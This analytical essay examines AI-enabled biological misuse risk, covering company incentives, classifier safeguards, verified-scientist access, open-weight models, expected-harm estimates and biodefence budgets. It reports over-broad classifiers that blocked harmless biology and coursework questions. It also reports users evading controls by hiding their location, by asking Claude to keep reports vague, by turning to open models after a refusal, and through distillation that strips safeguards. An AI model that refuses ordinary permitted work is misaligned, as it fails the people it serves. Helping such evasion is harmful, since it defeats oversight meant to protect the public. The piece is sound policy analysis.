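The sceptics interpret the evidence on intent more convincingly. Anyone using Claude from a country that Anthropic blocks has to hide their location, so doing so does little to distinguish a weapons scientist from an ambitious virologist. One researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the project involved, which is more suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Anthropic also has a financial interest in its conclusion from these cases that vetting is the only safe way to offer its strongest biology models, because it sells access to vetted researchers.

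But the inference from company laboratories to misuse is weak on either reading. These users were scientists, and in at least some cases they appeared to have the laboratories their projects required. Anthropic was selling the models in the second case, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, before it had a laboratory. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina notes in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026) that Claude only sped up the knowledge work and that the physical work remained. That is reassuring about novices, but much less so about trained people, who can do the physical work and may get more out of a model's advice.

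### Builders with other incentives

Universities and drug companies would keep building biological design tools even if every general AI company lost interest in biology. They already have laboratories, data and a reason to combine them. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus, according to Bettelheim and Owens. The team used a different kind of AI from the chatbots that dominate the debate about company incentives.

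Academic developers gain most when other scientists use and cite their work, so they have a reason to release their models to everyone. They may also have no paying customers to lose and no staff to check users. Researchers from several universities have complained that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments. Drug companies tend to keep their models private, because a model trained on private experiments is a trade secret. This keeps outsiders from using the model but doesn't stop a malicious employee.

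Developers of open-weight models compete for users who can switch to another free model in minutes. A refusal sends those users to a rival, while an effective safeguard may bring the developer no revenue. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they ask it, and so can't ban anyone or report a suspicious project. The developer's reputation may also suffer less, since undetected misuse doesn't make the news. Forkast, a trade publication, points out that the open biology model Evo 2 can be downloaded without any check on the user.

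*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which a researcher asked several models to research a method used on clinical samples, and an expert colleague graded the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 scored 75%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3, on its highest setting, and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 85%. DeepSeek's report took under four minutes and cost five cents. One question and one grader are too few to establish which model is better at biology, but a user refused by Opus 5.5 could still get the information from another model.

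Cremieux's guest author, an anonymous biologist, argues that because of Chinese models, American restrictions would delay access to the strongest capabilities by less than a year. Even if that is right, a delay of some months is useful if governments use it to improve screening or prepare hospitals, but it is weak support for a permanent gap between software and biology. Distillation may shorten the delay. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. A copied model can inherit some of Claude's ability without its safeguards.

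### Who pays for safeguards

Whether a capable model leads to misuse depends partly on how much its developer spends on preventing it. If somebody used a model to start an outbreak, most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that made it. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company tells investors that defending against AI's negative externalities is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". This acknowledges the conflict but isn't an admission of bad behaviour, since companies have legal reasons to disclose their problems before selling shares.

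In an invented example, a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year in lost sales and removes a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. On average, the safeguard saves society $1 billion a year, 20 times its cost. But the company comes out ahead only if it expects to bear more than 5% of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers or a ruined reputation. The real share could be higher or lower, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people a disaster harms.

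Blocking harmless questions, by contrast, costs the company money straight away. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. A guest post for Cremieux complained that the model would not help with coursework or personal health problems, and that outsiders could not inspect the tests said to justify the restrictions. A post on bede.im described the safeguards as erratic as well as strict. In one week, Claude Opus refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Such refusals annoy honest users and do little to prevent misuse.

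In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months, so the company chose to release it with one that would frustrate biologists for a while. Commercial pressure probably played a part. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, which also affect cybersecurity work. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure for the dangerous requests that get through, which makes the risk of the change harder for outsiders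 to judge than its benefit to customers.

This suggests that the incentive argument should be about commercial interest in biology, whether or not the company has a laboratory. A company that earns nothing from biology can block nearly all requests about it and lose little, as Anthropic did while it sold Fable 5 to programmers. A company that wants drug companies as customers can't do that for long, because caution costs it more money. But it also has a reason to pay for safeguards that can distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project, which a company that blocks everything doesn't need. Whether misuse becomes more likely depends on which effect is larger, and that may change from one model to the next.

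### Access for verified scientists

Companies have tried to avoid this choice by checking who the user is. Under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, approved scientists can use its strongest models with safeguards that permit more professional biology, while everyone else has stricter safeguards. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, when only American organisations could take part. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists vetted life scientists among those who can use the company's latest restricted model.

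OpenAI has several arrangements of this kind. It assesses institutions that want to use GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, on criteria that include legitimate research (*Request access*). It has a separate tier for vetted organisations that want to use its ordinary models (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI also pays for some developers of biological defences to use GPT-Rosalind (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

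Verified access improves a company's incentives to adopt strict safeguards. If the biologists who pay most can pass a check, the company loses less by refusing everyone else, and it can sell safety checks as part of the product. Suppose strict safeguards would cost a company $50 million a year in lost biology sales, and $40 million of that would come from large institutions that could pass a check. Verification would then reduce the loss to $10 million, plus the expense of running the checks. In the earlier example, the safeguard would pay for itself if the company expected to bear only a little over 1% of the damage.

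The losses still fall on scientists whom the programme leaves out, such as those in small companies, in poorer countries or between jobs. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered academic researchers cheap access to Claude in August 2026, but biologists and chemists still couldn't use the Fable models for professional research. Some of those left out will turn to open-weight models, where nobody watches for misuse.

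Like licences and supplier checks, verification does little to stop trusted insiders. States can give their own researchers genuine credentials, so companies have to decide which countries' institutions to trust. Weber wants them to deny access to scientists from Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing biological weapons. That would slow some dangerous work if the ban worked, but it would also exclude many ordinary scientists, and the September cases suggest that some of them would try to get access anyway.

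### Liability, reputation and regulation

Several pressures make a company bear more of the cost of misuse than the simple externality argument implies. Liability is probably the weakest of them for a biological catastrophe. Victims would have to trace an outbreak to a person, connect that person to a model, and show that the harm resulted from something the company should have prevented. Even then, the company might be unable to pay. Liability is a stronger pressure for smaller incidents, because the company might be able to pay for the damage and its own records could contain the evidence.

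Reputation matters most to companies that market themselves as careful. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives before its share offering, the company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A serious failure would be expensive for a company that has told investors this. But concern for reputation can also discourage a company from looking for misuse. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, which led to headlines about biological weapons that a competitor could avoid by never searching.

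Governments can penalize AI companies much faster than courts or customers can. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government was concerned about a weakness in the cybersecurity safeguards, but every AI company could see that a failed safeguard of any kind might suddenly take its best product off the market.

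That was a response to one incident, and the United States still has no general requirement to test models for biological risk. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the five cases but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal framework that put biological weapons first on its list of catastrophic risks for which developers should have duties. Such a law would help careful AI companies as binding screening rules help careful DNA suppliers. It would do less about models that people have already downloaded, or about developers in countries without similar rules.

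## Does a slower route mean a smaller risk?

Whether a slower route is also a smaller risk depends on its expected harm, which for a single route in a year is

E = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm when one does. The physical half of the argument is about P, and partly about N, since people who expect to fail may not try. It has no bearing on H.

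Suppose that attackers make 200 serious attempts a year using software, and that one in ten succeeds and does 1 unit of harm. That gives 20 incidents and 20 units of harm a year. In biology, suppose there is one attempt every five years, also with a one-in-ten chance of success, which gives 0.02 incidents a year. If each incident does 5,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 units a year. These numbers are illustrative, but in this example biology produces a thousandth as many incidents and carries five times the risk. With the same harm per incident, biology would be the smaller risk only if successful biological attacks happened less than once every 250 years.

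If biological incidents happened once every 50 years on average, about 82% of decades would pass without one, while software would cause around 200 incidents per decade. Anyone judging by the past decade would probably conclude, wrongly, that only software mattered.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put numbers into the same formula so that outsiders could compare AI companies' safety thresholds. For software, they had estimates of criminal losses and results from simulated attacks, but still had to guess many values. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

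*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a paper from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, puts the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But software also has a rare and very harmful form of misuse, and ordinary cybercrime is a poor guide to it. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that cuts off about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be some 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

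*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lack of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose. If no attack has started a large epidemic in 50 years, a standard calculation rules out, with 95% confidence, a constant rate above about 6% a year, or one every 17 years. Such a record is too short to distinguish a rate of one in 50 years from one in 250, and it covers a period when attackers had no help from AI.

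### Why attacks have been rare

Biological attacks may be rare because few people can carry them out or because few want to. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, which suggests that intent is scarce. But most of those graduates lack the particular skills and facilities needed. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera consulted two specialists who estimated how many people in American universities have them. One arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 and the other at 40 to 70. The absence of attacks is good evidence that hardly anyone wants to carry one out if thousands of people have been able to for years, but weak evidence if only about 50 have.

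Olvera's interviews with experienced biosecurity practitioners suggest that biological weapons are both hard to make and bad for nearly any practical purpose. The attacker cannot control when or where a disease spreads and cannot protect supporters without giving the plan away. AI also makes other kinds of attack easier, so it may not make biology more attractive by comparison. This reasoning is persuasive for groups with political aims, but it applies much less to someone who wants indiscriminate destruction, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader apparently did.

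Scarce intent keeps the number of attempts low, but spreading the ability can still raise it. The number of attempts by capable people is the number who are able multiplied by the share of them who want to try. If ability and intent are unrelated, ten times as many able people means ten times as many such attempts, whichever of the two was scarcer to begin with.

The growth is faster or slower if the people who gain the ability differ from those who already had it. Amodei fears that they will be more dangerous. Transformer quotes a passage from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* about "malicious (but otherwise average) people" who gain abilities that previously took years of study. Long training may filter such people out, or give them a career they don't want to lose. But specialists may be more likely to think of a biological attack and to expect it to work. Nobody has the data to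 decide between these possibilities.

Ability can also increase intent, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. The risk then grows faster than the number of people with the ability.

### The GovAI estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), also published by GovAI, is the most detailed public attempt to quantify this risk. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic, not states or larger organisations. Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable means, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would get past the other practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and the number of deaths if it does. The values come from past cases, comparisons with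 other kinds of violence, a survey and Righetti's judgement.

Without further help from AI, the model gives a 0.15% yearly chance of such an epidemic and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti then imagines an AI system that raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps them with planning. With no new safeguards, the yearly chance rises to about 1% and the expected deaths to 14,000. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such gain, so this scenario describes a possible future AI system.

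The number of able people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold, even though the scenario also doubles science graduates' willingness to try. Most of the newly able people are graduates without a PhD, and Righetti assumes that a biologist with a PhD is about ten times as likely to try as they are. In separate calculations, ability and intent strongly reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

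The estimates have very wide ranges. The 90% interval for the estimate of 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The headline numbers are also medians, the middle results of many simulations. Expected harm is an average, which a few terrible outcomes can pull far above the median. If the results follow the lognormal pattern that Righetti assumes for many of the inputs, their averages are roughly four times the medians.

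Using an American government figure for the value of preventing a death, Righetti prices the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, equal to the cost of a 20% rise in cybercrime. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. If worldwide costs differed by the same proportion, the difference would be $260 billion a year. But if the average biological harm is four times the median, the figure for biology rises to around $400 billion. These estimates count different things, so comparing them cannot establish which risk is larger, but it does show that biology isn't necessarily the smaller risk just because it is slow and rare.

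Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own values. Their medians showed a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. They had already seen a draft with Righetti's figures, which may have pulled their answers closer to his. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

Righetti says the present risk is well below other public health priorities, and thinks that even the higher estimates justify targeted safeguards but not overreaction.

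### What panels of experts predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written troubleshooting exam.

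Most respondents expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people a very similar question later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members, and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Even so, it looks as if the first panel overestimated how much a test score would matter.

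After the later group learned the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the median estimate among the 65 people who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of those 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The respondents expected 7% of novices with LLMs to finish the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The 2025 survey was more encouraging about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus in a laboratory. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' parameters private and prevented users from bypassing the safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. Neither condition holds today, since capable open-weight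 models exist and the American screening rules don't cover privately funded buyers.

In the 2026 survey that covered cybercrime, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, and placed deliberate weaponisation by people in a second tier. This supports the view that biological misuse is less likely, but not that its expected harm is smaller, because an accident that kills 50 people and an epidemic that kills a million count equally in the survey question.

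### How far to trust the numbers

There is no record of similar events to check these forecasts against. Righetti's estimate of willingness to try rests partly on about two cases in 30 years that seemed comparable, and different methods give answers several orders of magnitude apart. Public records also miss plots that failed unnoticed. For one toxin, they show about one American case every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions.

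The surveys have a similar weakness. In the later one, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, and the questions covered accidental releases from laboratories as well as attacks. The 2025 experts also gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written exam than if half of non-experts could do the laboratory work. The second condition is much closer to real harm, so the experts were probably not distinguishing finely between scenarios. Experts have also been too pessimistic before. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, but no biological attack with mass casualties followed.

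Sceptics also question who is estimating the risk. Olvera argues that the people who understand biological weapons best rarely write about them in public, and that advocacy groups have an incentive to concentrate on the worst cases. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues objected that nobody had a detailed model connecting access to information with real-world harm. Righetti has since built one, but it still relies on judgement at every step.

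These objections are good reasons not to quote 0.3% or 14,000 deaths as measurements, but they don't justify treating the risk as zero, because anyone who dismisses it is also relying on an estimate, usually an unstated one. Stating the numbers lets a sceptic say which one is wrong. For example, a reader who thinks Righetti has overestimated intent by a factor of ten can divide the result by ten and decide whether the remaining risk is still worth acting on.

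### Defence is slower as well

H, the harm done by a successful attack, depends partly on how quickly defenders respond. A software company can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers over the internet, but many stay vulnerable because their owners don't install it or their systems are too old to accept it. Forecasters in the 2026 survey who predicted high cybercrime losses mentioned old systems and human behaviour.

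In biology, defenders may need months to produce something that works. The COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest on record, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. Tests, isolation and protective equipment can help sooner, but only once somebody has noticed the outbreak. The Belfer Center warns that public health systems often identify a threat after it has begun to spread.

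Lost time does a lot of harm when infections multiply. If cases double every ten days, a month's delay leaves defenders with eight times as many cases. Some malicious programs also copy themselves, but the owner of an infected computer can disconnect it and restore the data from a backup.

The slowness of biology therefore hinders defenders as well as attackers. If biological misuse arrives five years later than it otherwise would, and then causes the 100 units of expected harm a year from the earlier example, the delay alone prevents 500 units. If governments use the five years for preparations that halve the harm of each attack, they prevent another 50 units every year for as long as they maintain them. Preparations maintained for more than ten years would prevent more harm than the delay itself.

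### Who pays for biological defence

Companies buy protection against cyberattacks because they expect to need it. GovAI estimates that the world spends about $100 billion a year on additional cyber defence. A treatment for a disease that may never appear has few private buyers, so governments have to pay for most of it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, a company could spend $1 billion developing a treatment and sell $5 billion of it in an outbreak that has a 1% chance of happening each year. It would earn an average of $50 million a year before the expense of making the doses, but its investors might want $100 million. If the treatment would prevent $100 billion of damage in that outbreak, it would be worth an average of $1 billion a year to society. The company can't charge for most of that benefit, partly because much of it goes to people who never take the treatment but avoid infection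 because others did. A market can therefore fail to supply something worth many times its cost.

The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the US government's preparedness agency, ASPR, estimates that federal agencies need $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029 for vaccines, treatments, tests and stockpiles for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies. If funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026, they would fall $33.5 billion short. ASPR adds that Congress has never provided enough to meet all the requirements, and that the country may lose finished products that have no commercial market. Even so, ASPR's development programme had supported 110 approved or cleared products by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024.

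The agencies estimated their own needs without weighing them against other uses of the money, so the estimate is not a neutral measure of the gap. The shortfall is also calculated on the assumption that Congress accepts the president's figures, which it often doesn't. For 2026, the president requested $750 million for the national stockpile of emergency medicines, and Congress provided $1 billion.

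For 2027, the president has again requested less money. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would reduce funding for the development programme from $1,050 million to $654 million, and for Project BioShield, which buys products for emergencies, from $850 million to $725 million. It would increase a separate line for pandemic preparedness and biodefence from $10 million to $327 million. ASPR has not adjusted the figures to make the years comparable, so some of the apparent cuts may be money moved between programmes.

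Preparation needs a clear plan and staff as well as money. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations says in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026) that the multiyear budget contains no cohesive plan, and that divided responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities. When Ebola broke out in Africa in 2026, American officials still planned to begin work on candidate treatments and vaccines for the species responsible during the outbreak. The year before, according to Transformer, the Trump administration had laid off nearly a quarter of the federal health department's staff, whose agencies fund research, trace outbreaks and approve vaccines.
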